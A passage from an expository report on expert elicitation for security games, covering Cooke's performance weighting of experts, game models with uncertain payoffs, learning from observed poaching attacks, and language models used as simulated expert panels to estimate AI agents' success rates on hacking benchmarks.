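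The weights can greatly change the result of a security game. Suppose A, B and C are the firewall experts from the previous section, who put a ransomware crew's chance of success at 2%, 10% and 50%. The crew attacks only if C is right. Equal weights give C a one-in-three chance of being right, and the company's average loss is $167,000. Cooke's weights with no cut-off reduce that chance to 0.35% and the average loss to about $1,700.

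This is a harsh penalty for giving ranges that were too narrow, because the payoff table uses only the average. C had no tendency to guess too high or too low, since five of the ten true answers fell below C's medians and five above. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, acknowledge that neither score rewards an expert for medians close to the truth, but they argue from their data that better medians come as a side benefit.

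### Do the weights work on new questions?

In early comparisons, pools with Cooke's weights did better than pools with equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons judged the pools by the same measure, the product of accuracy and information, and on the same seed questions that had been used to set the weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the method needed testing on questions not used to set the weights.

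Cross-validation is the usual way to test the weights. With ten seed questions, the analyst calculates weights from eight, scores the experts' weighted estimates on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Abigail Colson and Cooke applied the procedure in 2017 to 33 professional studies carried out since 2006, with 320 experts. Cooke and colleagues extended it to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49, and their combined score was 1.63 times as high on average (geometric mean).

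This answers Clemen's objection, but the performance-weighted pools scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. They were slightly less accurate statistically than the equal-weight pools, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. The gain also depended partly on having at least one good expert. The ratio averaged 2.1 where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 elsewhere.

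A modeller who needs one number for a payoff table cares more about how close the pooled estimate is to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared three such estimates: the average of the experts' medians, the median of an equal-weight pool of their distributions, and the median of a performance-weighted pool. The typical error of the average was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median, which implies that errors with equal weights were about 1.13 times those with performance weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling whole distributions, which an analyst can do without seed questions.

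One of their examples shows why pooling helps. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because some were very high, but the medians of both pools were close to 200. A payoff table needs a mean, though, and the mean of an equal-weight pool is the average of the experts' means, so a few very high answers would raise it too. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme errors are so common in experts' point forecasts that the average may not stabilize as more forecasts are added.

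Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring experts were really better than the others or just lucky. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 shuffled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It was above it in 20. This is strong evidence of real differences, although they estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

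Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and close collaborators. Other researchers wrote their own cross-validation programs, with mixed results, and Cooke found errors in some of them. For two studies from a 2011 paper by Franco Flandoli and colleagues, Cooke compared the published results with those of a program checked against the standard software. The corrected results were worse for performance weights in both studies, though in one they still scored higher than equal weights. In the other, a study of Vesuvius, the published combined scores were 0.377 for performance weights and 0.365 for equal weights, and the corrected scores were 0.231 and 0.380. These tests calculated the weights from only seven or eight questions, about half of those available, which put performance weights at a disadvantage, but a security analyst may not have many more questions to use.

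Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, compared the weights on simulated experts and judged them by a penalty for percentiles far from the truth, rather than by Cooke's own scores. With eight experts and 20 seed questions, Cooke's weights without a cut-off reduced the average penalty on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off chosen in the usual way, the average penalty ranged from 6% lower than with equal weights to 1% higher. The cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, which removed most of the benefit of averaging. Simulated experts are simpler than real ones, but on this evidence an analyst should start without a cut-off.

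*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on language models instead of people. It reports that the weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. They helped most when the panel included unreliable models.

### Too few questions, or too many alike

Calleo also re-scored 45 published studies, which had between seven and 21 seed questions, with a median of ten. Ten questions are enough to identify a poor expert like C but not to rank good ones. A perfectly calibrated expert's accuracy score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is an even chance that one of two such experts will score more than twice as high as the other. A's lead over B in the example could easily be luck.

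Weights based on so few questions can also be unstable. One of Cooke and colleagues' studies, on melting ice sheets, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When they recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts got some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

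Adding seed questions helps only if they are different enough, because the accuracy test assumes that the questions are independent, and they often share a cause. Suppose an analyst had asked experts in the summer of 2026 to estimate the number of cyberattacks that autumn in each of ten industries. An expert who didn't foresee the rise in AI-assisted attacks could have been too low on most of them. If 0, 1, 4 and 5 of the true values fell in the expert's four ranges, from lowest to highest, the accuracy score would be about 0.0003. The test would count one bad mistake as five separate ones.

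Calleo measured this effect in simulations. With ten independent seed questions, 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. That share rose to 14.3% with ten strongly related questions and 68.4% with 100. Adding more strongly related questions therefore makes the test less fair.

Two of the real studies that Calleo examined concerned political violence and terrorism. Their seed questions were about similar quantities, such as numbers of terrorist attacks, in different regions and periods. By Calleo's main estimate, the 21 questions in one study carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the 18 in the other about as much as 13. Correcting for this raised one terrorism expert's accuracy score from 0.015 to 0.079 and their weight from 14% to 22%. But the size of the correction depends on how the questions are assumed to be related, and under other reasonable assumptions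 the same expert scored 0.017. In the simulations, the correction made the scores fairer but didn't improve the pooled forecasts.

### When the weights silence an expert

The method can also leave a decision almost entirely to one expert. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave one of them 98.2% of the total. Weights only show how experts compare with one another. The analyst should therefore check the scores first, because a defender has little reason to trust the best-scoring expert if everyone scored badly.

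Critics worry that concentrating weight this way discards minority views. Cooke replies that experts who receive no weight are not rejected, because the remaining experts already cover what they contributed. He adds that the value of these unweighted experts becomes clear when the analyst removes experts one at a time to test whether the result is robust. This reply is reasonable when several experts say similar things, but it doesn't help in the firewall example, where only C thinks the attack would pay.

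The analyst can instead work out how much weight C would need to change the decision. If C is right, the crew attacks and the company loses $500,000 on average. A $20,000 control that stops the attack completely is worth buying if C has more than a 4% chance of being right. Cooke's weight for C is far below 4%, but it comes from ten questions on which C's only visible fault was overconfidence, so a cautious company might well buy the control. If the control cost $100,000, the threshold would be 20%, and ignoring C would be easier to defend.

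### Performance weights in security

Security researchers began using the method more than a decade ago. Cooke's list of studies since 2006 includes one on terrorism by Vicki Bier. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used the classical model to combine experts' estimates of the time needed to find a zero-day flaw.

Sommestad and colleagues also applied this method to remote code execution, asking experts about 24 attack scenarios, 16 against servers and eight against clients (programs people run, such as web browsers). The weighted estimates of the success rate ranged from 15% to 67% for servers and from 43% to 67% for clients. An attack that costs $300,000 and is worth $1 million if it succeeds would be profitable on average in every client scenario but not in the hardest server scenario. A defender who believed these figures would expect server protection to deter some attackers and would look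 for another way to protect clients.

The reliability of the weighted estimates depends partly on the seed questions. Without data on how often an attack succeeds, an analyst can't use its success rate as a seed question and has to test the experts on related subjects. Reliability also depends on how many experts contribute to the estimates. In Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies, about three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, so published estimates from this method often reflect the views of very few people.

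Holm and colleagues compared experts' estimates with actual attacks in the Baltic exercise. Their results suggest that weighting by expertise helps, but the evidence is weak because there were only 15 experts.

Some analysts weight experts without testing them. Shaffer and Voicu weight experts by self-rated expertise. They calculate the mean and median estimates of how well a control works, with and without the weights, and use the lowest of the four results. This is a cautious way to deal with doubtful weights, though it would bias a game towards expecting more attacks to succeed. They could replace the self-ratings with accuracy scores fairly easily, because their experts already give a median and a 90th percentile, which divide the possible values into three bins with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Later tests of the controls would supply the true answers.

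### Finding seed questions

A good seed question is close to the question of interest, has an answer the analyst can check, and can't be looked up. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* distinguishes predictions from questions about the past, and questions in the expert's own field from those in adjacent fields. It favors predictions, and this preference matters more now that an expert answering from home can ask an AI model for a published figure.

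General-knowledge questions can't replace technical questions in testing experts. In an early experiment, Cooke and colleagues tested teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers did much better on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general ones.

Several sources could supply better questions for a security game.

| Source | Possible seed question | Main weakness |
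|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | Of 50 attempts next month, how many will get past the new filter? | Testers mostly use known techniques |
| Security exercises | How many of six teams will lose control of a server on the first day? | The network and the attackers may be unusual |
| Public records | How many flaws will the US government add to its catalogue of exploited flaws next month? | The answer says nothing about the chance that an attack succeeds |
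| Laboratory tests | Of 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits, how many succeeded? | Experts may know the published answer |

The last question, from Holm and Sommestad's test, would show whether an expert knows how often unmodified exploits fail, but not how well they judge skilled attackers.

Staged attacks are probably the best source of test questions for experts who estimate penetration probabilities, because they measure nearly the same thing. A company could ask one question about each of ten controls, and the answers would depend less on one another than answers to ten questions about phishing. The tests would cost money, and the company would have to wait for the results before calculating any weights. If it can afford to test the control that the game is about, it should do that first and use the experts only for what the test leaves uncertain.

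Seed questions also use experts' time. At Hemming and colleagues' limit of 15 to 20 questions a day, ten seed questions would take at least half the day. Cooke and colleagues consider the effort manageable, because analysts who define their main questions precisely often find related measurements along the way. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it to the people who must act on the result.

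### Secret and novel attacks

The estimate a defender most needs is often for an attack that nobody has seen, and no seed question can match it exactly. The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better across the questions in one study, but not that they would still be better if attackers changed their methods.

Part of the skill probably carries over to unfamiliar attacks, because an expert who has learned how often they are surprised may give suitably wide ranges for those attacks. Knowledge is less likely to carry over. Someone who knows how often staff click on phishing emails may have no idea how well a firewall would resist a new kind of exploit, and could give a wide range around a poor median.

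Incident records also miss stealthy attacks. If these succeed more often than recorded attacks, seed questions based on the records will favour experts who underestimate the true success rates. Government agencies could reduce this bias by testing experts with clearance on secret incidents, but attacks that nobody has detected would still be missing.

A red team could test how well experts judge an attack that is new to them. It would develop a technique without publishing it, ask the experts to estimate how often it will get past several defences, and then try it. The analyst could compare the experts' scores on this test with their scores on familiar attacks. If the two sets of scores rank the experts differently, weights from familiar attacks are a poor basis for predicting new ones.

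Seed questions can't test experts on most of what an attacker thinks and wants. An analyst can't check how much a terrorist values publicity, for example, so there is no known answer to score the experts against. A high score on technical questions is no reason to trust an expert's view of motives. The analyst could use the scores to weight the experts' estimates of penetration probabilities, but weight their estimates of the attacker's benefit equally. The analyst could then check whether the recommended defence changes when the scores are used to weight both sets of estimates.

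## Game models that allow for uncertain inputs

Nobody can test an expert's estimate of what a target is worth to a terrorist, so an analyst may have only a range, such as "between 4 and 12", and no good reason to choose one number from it. An ordinary security game requires a single number, and a small error in that number can change the recommended defence. Researchers have therefore developed games that use ranges or probability distributions instead. These games still rely on experts, but for different judgements, and some lead to much more cautious defences than others.

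### One guard and a target of uncertain value

Suppose one guard can watch either of two targets. Target A is worth 10, and target B is worth v, which is somewhere between 4 and 12. An attacker gains the target's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the defender loses what the attacker gains.

If the guard is at A with probability c, and otherwise at B, the attacker expects 10(1 − c) from attacking A and vc from attacking B. The attacker knows both v and c and chooses the larger amount. The defender's average loss is lowest when the two amounts are equal, at c = 10/(10 + v), and is then 10v/(10 + v). A defender who doesn't know v could still choose c in several ways:

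- The midpoint method treats v as exactly 8, which gives c = 0.556.
- The worst-case solution makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be. The largest loss comes when v is 12, so c = 0.455.
- Minimax regret makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. Regret is greatest at one end of the range or the other, so the analyst balances the two ends by solving 10(1 − c) − 2.86 = 12c − 5.45, which gives c = 0.573.

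The table shows the defender's average loss for three possible values of B.

| Method | c | Loss if B is worth 4 | Loss if B is worth 8 | Loss if B is worth 12 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.556 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 1.59 |
| Worst case | 0.455 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 2.60 |
| Minimax regret | 0.573 | 4.27 | 4.58 | 6.87 | 1.42 |
| Best possible if v were known | varies | 2.86 | 4.44 | 5.45 | 0 |

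The worst-case solution guarantees an average loss of no more than 5.45, which no other schedule can do. But if B is worth only 4, the defender loses nearly twice as much as necessary. Minimax regret keeps the defender within 1.42 of the best possible result, but the loss can reach 6.87. A defender who must keep the average loss to 6 or less therefore needs the worst-case solution. The midpoint shortcut is only slightly worse than minimax regret in this game.

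### Probabilities for each type of attacker

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy without knowing which type of attacker will respond. Experts have to list the types, give each a probability and estimate its payoffs. ARMOR, the system at Los Angeles airport, works this way, with types such as serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals. A game with ten targets and one attacker type needs 40 payoffs, four for each target, and each additional type adds 20.

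Suppose some attackers value B at 4 and the rest at 12, and the defender's loss again equals the attacker's gain. If fewer than 45.5% of attackers value B at 12, c = 0.714 gives the lowest average loss. Above 45.5%, c = 0.455 does. Changing an expert's estimate of that share from 45% to 46% therefore moves the guard from A to B on a quarter of all nights, although the two schedules give nearly the same average loss this close to the threshold. With a larger error, such as an estimate of 40% when the true share is 60%, the defender loses 6.29 on average instead of 5.45.

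An expert might instead consider every value between 4 and 12 equally likely. The best c is then 0.556, which happens to match the result of the midpoint method. But the average loss is 5.0, higher than the 4.44 calculated from the midpoint, because the attacker knows B's value and can exploit the schedule when it is wrong for that value.

These games can take a long time to solve. The simplest method treats each combination of the types' choices as one strategy of a single attacker. With ten targets, three types have 1,000 combinations and six types have a million. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced DOBSS, the algorithm behind ARMOR. DOBSS keeps the types separate, so for six types it needs only 60 yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a particular type attacks a particular target. It finds their values and the guard's schedule in a single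 optimisation.

The time needed can still grow exponentially, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, reports that even simple security games with several attacker types are NP-hard. The version in which both sides move at the same time may not be. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm for it that seems fast, but they have not been able to prove that it always is.

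Continuous distributions are harder still because no exact algorithm exists for them, according to Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*. Analysts instead draw thousands of possible attackers at random, much as in adversarial risk analysis, and look for a schedule that does well against the sample. In Kiekintveld and colleagues' tests on randomly generated games, treating the mean payoff as exact gave poor results every time. The midpoint's good result in the two-target game is therefore no reason to rely on it in other games.

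### Random variation and ignorance

A probability of 45% for a type of attacker can mean either that there are many attackers and 45% of them value B at 12, or that there is only one attacker and the defender is 45% sure that this attacker values B at 12. Good and bad nights average out over many attackers, but a defender who has guessed wrong about a single attacker will have the wrong schedule every night.

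*Quantifying Mixed Uncertainties in Cyber Attacker Payoffs* (Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2015), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses ordinary probability distributions for random variation, such as changes in an attacker's payoffs over time. For uncertainty that comes from ignorance, it uses probability boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for the chance that a quantity falls below any given value.

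Suppose the cost of an attack is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range $100k wide, but the analyst knows only that the range starts somewhere between $50k and $100k. The chance that an attack costs less than $120k is then 70% if the range starts at $50k and 20% if it starts at $100k. The probability box includes both figures. A single distribution would give one figure, something like 45%, without showing that better information could change it a lot. Learning more about where the range starts would narrow the gap between the two figures, but costs would still vary from one attack to the next.

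PNNL's *Captured by the Game* (2016) describes a related framework for an attacker who must get through several firewalls and servers to steal data from a workstation. It models how the payoff depends on the attacker's type, both sides' actions and the changing state of the system, and analysts can use the resulting distributions in a game. A defender with an estimate of "between 20% and 70%" still needs a rule for choosing an action, such as the worst-case rule or minimax regret.

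### Ranges with a worst-case solution

Kiekintveld and colleagues ask experts only for the lowest and highest plausible values of the attacker's payoffs at each target. They argue that experts find this easier than describing whole distributions, which is probably true. They assume the defender's payoffs are known.

For any schedule, the analyst first finds the highest minimum payoff among the targets, which is what the attacker can be sure of getting. The attacker might choose any target whose maximum payoff is at least that high. With c = 0.573 in the two-target game, A gives the attacker 4.27 for certain and B gives between 2.29 and 6.87, so the attacker might choose either. The defender assumes the attacker will choose whichever of the possible targets would hurt the defender most, and looks for the schedule that makes this outcome least bad.

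The method's main advantage is speed. The algorithm picks a payoff for the defender and checks whether the available guards could guarantee it, then tries a higher one if they could and a lower one if they couldn't. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method took to solve games with 300 targets. In the same tests, the schedules reduced the defender's payoff only slightly when the attackers' payoffs matched the original estimates.

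This caution can be excessive. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, give an example with one guard and three targets. The defender knows almost nothing about the attacker, whose payoffs could fall anywhere within the same wide ranges at every target.

| Target | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded | Guard's time, worst case | Guard's time, minimax regret |
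|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −6 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 | −6 | 5 | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 0% | 22% |

The worst-case solution is a poor choice here, and few security managers would adopt it. It keeps the guard permanently at target 1 because an unguarded attack there would be the worst outcome of all, even though guarding that target does almost no good. If the attacker prefers target 2, the defender gets −6 when 5 was possible, a regret of 11. Minimax regret spreads the guard's time over all three targets and has a maximum regret of 6.2.

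### Computing minimax regret

Minimax regret needs the same ranges from experts as the worst-case solution, but more computing. There are infinitely many payoffs within the ranges, so Nguyen and colleagues work with a growing sample:

1. Draw some possible payoffs at random from the ranges.
2. Find the schedule with the lowest maximum regret over that sample.
3. Search the full ranges for the payoffs that give this schedule the highest regret.
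4. Add those payoffs to the sample and repeat until the maximum regret over the sample matches the maximum over the full ranges.

In 2014 this took about ten minutes for 50 targets. A later version for zero-sum games, from *Making the most of Our Regrets* by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, solved games with 800 targets in 53 seconds on average. It also allows for uncertainty in the defender's payoffs, as in the two-target game, where the defender is unsure of both sides' gains and losses at B.

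### Choosing the next question

Regret also helps an analyst decide what to ask the expert next. Suppose the expert in the two-target game can't narrow the range of 4 to 12 unaided, but can say whether B is worth more or less than 8. If the expert says less, the analyst recalculates with a range of 4 to 8, which gives c = 0.644 and a maximum regret of 0.71. If the expert says more, the range is 8 to 12, which gives c = 0.500 and a maximum regret of 0.55. Either answer cuts the maximum regret by at least half from the original 1.42.

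The analyst can make this calculation before asking any questions. Suppose A's value is also uncertain, between 9 and 11, which raises the maximum regret to 1.75. Asking whether B is worth more than 8 would reduce it to 0.94 or less. Asking whether A is worth more than 10 could leave it as high as 1.60, so the analyst should ask about B first.

Some questions would waste time, such as asking the value of an added target C that is worth between 0 and 2.8. The attacker can always expect at least 2.86 from A or B, even if B is worth only 4, so C's value doesn't affect the schedule. An analyst who kept halving the widest range would ask about B twice and then about C.

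*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two approaches on randomly generated planning problems outside security. Choosing questions by regret almost eliminated the regret, while leaving the inputs very uncertain. Choosing questions to halve the widest range reduced regret more slowly.

Nguyen and colleagues developed the first such procedure for security games. Each question concerns one target and asks whether the attacker's reward and penalty there are above or below the midpoints of their ranges, so it has four possible answers. They tested several ways to choose the target:

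- "Myopic" calculates the regret after each of the four answers and picks the target with the largest average reduction.
- "Optimistic" assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs now causing the maximum regret.
- "Pessimistic" assumes that it won't.
- "Random" picks any target.

With five targets, the myopic method worked best, but only slightly, and it took about 20 times as long as the others. With 20 targets, it was too slow to use. The optimistic method then reduced regret significantly faster than the random or pessimistic methods and took only 8% longer than the random one, so it looks like the sensible choice for most games.

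These tests used generated games and no human experts. The procedure treats every answer as correct, which is risky with real people. If the expert says that B is worth less than 8 but it is worth 12, the regret is 2.27, which is worse than if the analyst had not asked. A simple precaution is to let the ranges overlap by treating "less than 8" as "less than 9" and "more than 8" as "more than 7". The maximum regret after the question is then 0.89 instead of 0.71, but that maximum still holds if the expert is wrong by one unit.

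The analyst also can't promise the expert a short interview. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that minimax regret gives a limit on the loss once the questions have been answered, but no advance limit on the number of questions needed to bring the regret down to a given level. It adds that a low regret for one set of options may not hold for another. Hiring a second guard, for example, changes the defender's options, so the analyst may need to ask more questions.

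### Payoffs that are whole distributions

In *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017), Stefan Rass, a computer scientist at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, puts a distribution in each cell of the payoff table. Each expert chooses a loss category for every pair of attack and defence, skipping any pair they know nothing about. His example has six categories, from 1 (negligible) to 6 (critical, such as the theft of intellectual property worth over €1 million). Experts answer alone and anonymously. The cell then holds the histogram of their answers, so the experts don't have to agree on a single figure. This is in effect a linear pool with equal weights.

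Rass assumes that the attacker wants to hurt the defender as much as possible, so experts don't need to estimate the attacker's motives. If the estimated losses are right, a real attacker can't do more damage than the model predicts. Rass, König and Schauer (2022) prefer this approach to a Bayesian game in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, because an analyst who finds it hard to specify one game would have to specify several.

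The method needs a rule for choosing between two distributions, and Rass and colleagues use one that favours the lower chance of the worst loss. Suppose nine of ten experts rate the damage under one defence as 2 and the tenth rates it as 6, while all ten rate the damage under another defence as 4. The rule favours the second defence, although nine experts think it does worse. A company that could not survive a category 6 loss might agree with that choice, but for anyone else the rule gives a single pessimistic expert a lot of influence.

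The ranking can also depend on how much the analyst smooths the histograms. Rass smooths each one by spreading every answer over the neighbouring categories, partly so that no category is left empty. If the analyst spreads the answers widely enough, some of the ten 4s end up in category 6 and the first defence becomes the better one.

A more basic problem is that the histogram may not show how likely each loss is. Rass treats the share of experts who name a category as a sign of its likelihood. But an expert who thinks that an attack usually does little damage and is ruinous one time in 20 can name only one category in the basic survey. A 10% bar at category 6 may therefore show how many experts are worried rather than how often the loss would occur. Rass also lets experts name several categories with different likelihoods, which is better, but then they have to estimate probabilities, which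 the basic survey doesn't require.

These games are also harder to solve than they first seemed. One common method is fictitious play, in which a computer plays the game against itself many times, with each side choosing its best reply to what the other has done so far. Rass and colleagues explain in a correction to their original paper that this method can settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium. Researchers have since introduced a different solution for such games, the lexicographic Nash equilibrium.

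### Learning from observed attacks

A defender can also learn how attackers value targets by observing which ones they attack. If the guard in the two-target game is at A with probability 0.573 and the attacker chooses B, then B must be worth at least 7.46 to the attacker. An attack on A would have shown that B is worth no more than that. Observing the attack is much like asking an expert whether B is worth more than 7.46, except that the answer comes from the attacker and the defender may suffer a loss to get it. The inference assumes that the attacker knows the schedule, chooses the most profitable target and isn't trying to mislead the defender.

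Poaching attacks are common enough to test this approach. Nguyen and colleagues used a year of ranger patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, containing 40,611 observations. They divided the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre and counted 2,352 poaching attacks in 2012. They fitted several models to 80% of the attacks and tested them on the rest.

The most successful model, called SUQR-4, makes the chance of an attack on a cell proportional to

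exp(w₁ × patrol coverage + w₂ × animal density + w₃ × penalty + w₄ × distance)

where distance is measured from the nearest of ten entry points and the weights w₁ to w₄ come from the data. A poacher in this model tends towards attractive cells but doesn't always choose the best one. The model scored 0.73 on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Leaving out distance reduced the score to 0.67. A model in which poachers always make the best choice predicted extremely badly, which should worry anyone who uses exact best replies to predict real criminals.

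The test attacks came from the same year as the attacks used to fit the model, so the score doesn't show how well the model would predict attacks in the next year. The rangers could also record attacks only where they patrolled, so a cell they never visited may look safe for that reason alone.

Nguyen and colleagues combined this kind of model with minimax regret in an algorithm called ARROW, for parks where animal density is uncertain. On ten random sets of 50 cells, ARROW's patrols had a much lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols. This is weak evidence that ARROW's patrols would stop more poaching, because the researchers added the uncertainty ranges themselves and scored both sets of patrols on the quantity that ARROW was designed to minimise.

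They also simulated a drone that surveys three neighbouring cells per flight and halves the uncertainty about each. Choosing the route by its likely effect on regret worked significantly better than choosing it at random. A park can therefore use the procedure for questioning experts to decide what to measure instead, which avoids wrong answers from experts as long as the drone counts animals accurately.

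Learning requires many attacks by people whose aims stay fairly constant. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, criticise earlier methods for making strong assumptions about the data or for using very poor defences while collecting it. A park may accept poor patrols for a few weeks to learn where poachers go, but an airport can't leave a terminal exposed to see whether terrorists attack it. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) allows for several attackers at once, whose types and intensity of attack vary from round to round. This is more realistic for computer networks, but the defender has more to learn and will probably need more data.

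In *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, Nguyen writes that the choice between probabilistic models and methods that need no probabilities generally depends on the available data. This seems right, since a bank that sees thousands of fraud attempts a month can estimate the share of each type of attacker, while a port that has never been attacked would have to invent it.

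### Wrong ranges and missing attacks

Nguyen and colleagues argue that in counter-terrorism, assessing a probability distribution can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs. But ranges also come from experts, who tend to make them too narrow. If B is really worth 16, the minimax-regret schedule has a regret of 3.01, more than twice its supposed maximum of 1.42. The worst-case schedule has a regret of only 1.12 because it gives B more protection.

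Asking for wider ranges makes such surprises less likely but weakens the advice. If the range for B were 2 to 20, the lowest achievable maximum regret would be 3.33. The result also depends only on the two ends of the range, which experts know least about.

An analyst who wants to turn a distribution into a range faces the same difficulty. Kiekintveld and colleagues set each range to extend a chosen number of standard deviations either side of the mean. They found no obvious way to choose that number, so they tried values from 0.6 to 2.0 and kept whichever worked best. Their ranges then performed about as well as methods that used the full distributions. A defender can also test several widths on simulated attackers, but the results will be only as reliable as the distribution used to simulate them.

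None of these methods helps if the analyst has left out an attack. Suppose the guard's employer has a third target, worth 9, that nobody listed. The attacker can take it without risk, so the average loss is 9 under every schedule in the first table. If B is worth 8, a defender who knew about the third target could have reduced the average loss to 5.95 by dividing the guard's time among all three. The regret is therefore 3.05, and asking more questions about B would not have revealed the missing target.

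The unobserved attribute in Wang and Bier's rankings is a partial safeguard because it can show that a list of motives is incomplete. For one of their two invented experts, the attribute received 40% of the weight when the model included only population and property losses, but 18% when it also included air departures and bridge traffic. However, the attribute only changes how attractive the listed cities are, so a city that isn't on the list still can't be attacked in the model.

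Rass says the list of threats should be comprehensive and ideally exhaustive, and recommends security standards as a source. But standards mostly describe attacks that someone has already thought of. A red team free to attack however it likes is more likely to find a target missing from the list, and the analyst should let it try before asking experts to put ranges on the listed targets.

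## Language models as substitute experts

Games that accept ranges still need experts to supply the ranges, and experts' time limits how large a model can be. Murray and colleagues note that a risk model often has tens of inputs. Their nine attack scenarios required thousands of estimates, and their human panel spent weeks or months on only one scenario. Lorenz and Fritz mention a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, that took several hundred experts several years.

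Researchers have therefore tried replacing experts with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts in about 11 minutes, at a cost of $11 with one model and $76 with another. If such estimates were reliable, a company that couldn't afford a panel of experts could fill in a whole payoff table and update it whenever attackers changed their methods.

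### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz call their procedure Scalable Delphi. It follows the Delphi method, but a language model plays every part:

1. The analyst writes the question, a briefing and descriptions of five imaginary experts, called personas. For cyber security these are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
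2. The model answers separately as each persona, giving an estimate, a plausible range and reasons.
3. The model then acts as a mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each persona receives the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
5. The analyst takes the mean of the final estimates, or the median if they are very skewed.

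With a language model, the analyst can change one part of the briefing and run everything again, which is rarely possible with human experts. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%, but nobody knows yet whether the lower estimates are more accurate.

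### Tests against known answers

Nobody has recorded the true breach probabilities, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on a similar quantity that has been measured, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others and asked for the missing number. These tests used a single round, without a mediator. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with the error from guessing the average of the other results in the last column.

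| Test | Agents | Task | Correlation with true rates | Mean error in points | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | Find, exploit or patch flaws in real systems | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | Solve hacking puzzles | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | Write exploits that demonstrate known flaws | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

These are good results, though the BountyBench correlation overstates the panels' accuracy. Agents patch flaws far more often than they find them, so guessing the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

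The panels did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. A panel that guesses near the average of the visible results would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the test barely helped. With the names visible, one persona reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than a model that scored 60% but stronger than one that scored 22.5%, and estimated about 30%.

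To check whether the models had remembered the published scores, Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the Cybench scores without showing any other results. The errors were about three to four times as large, so memory explains little of the accuracy.

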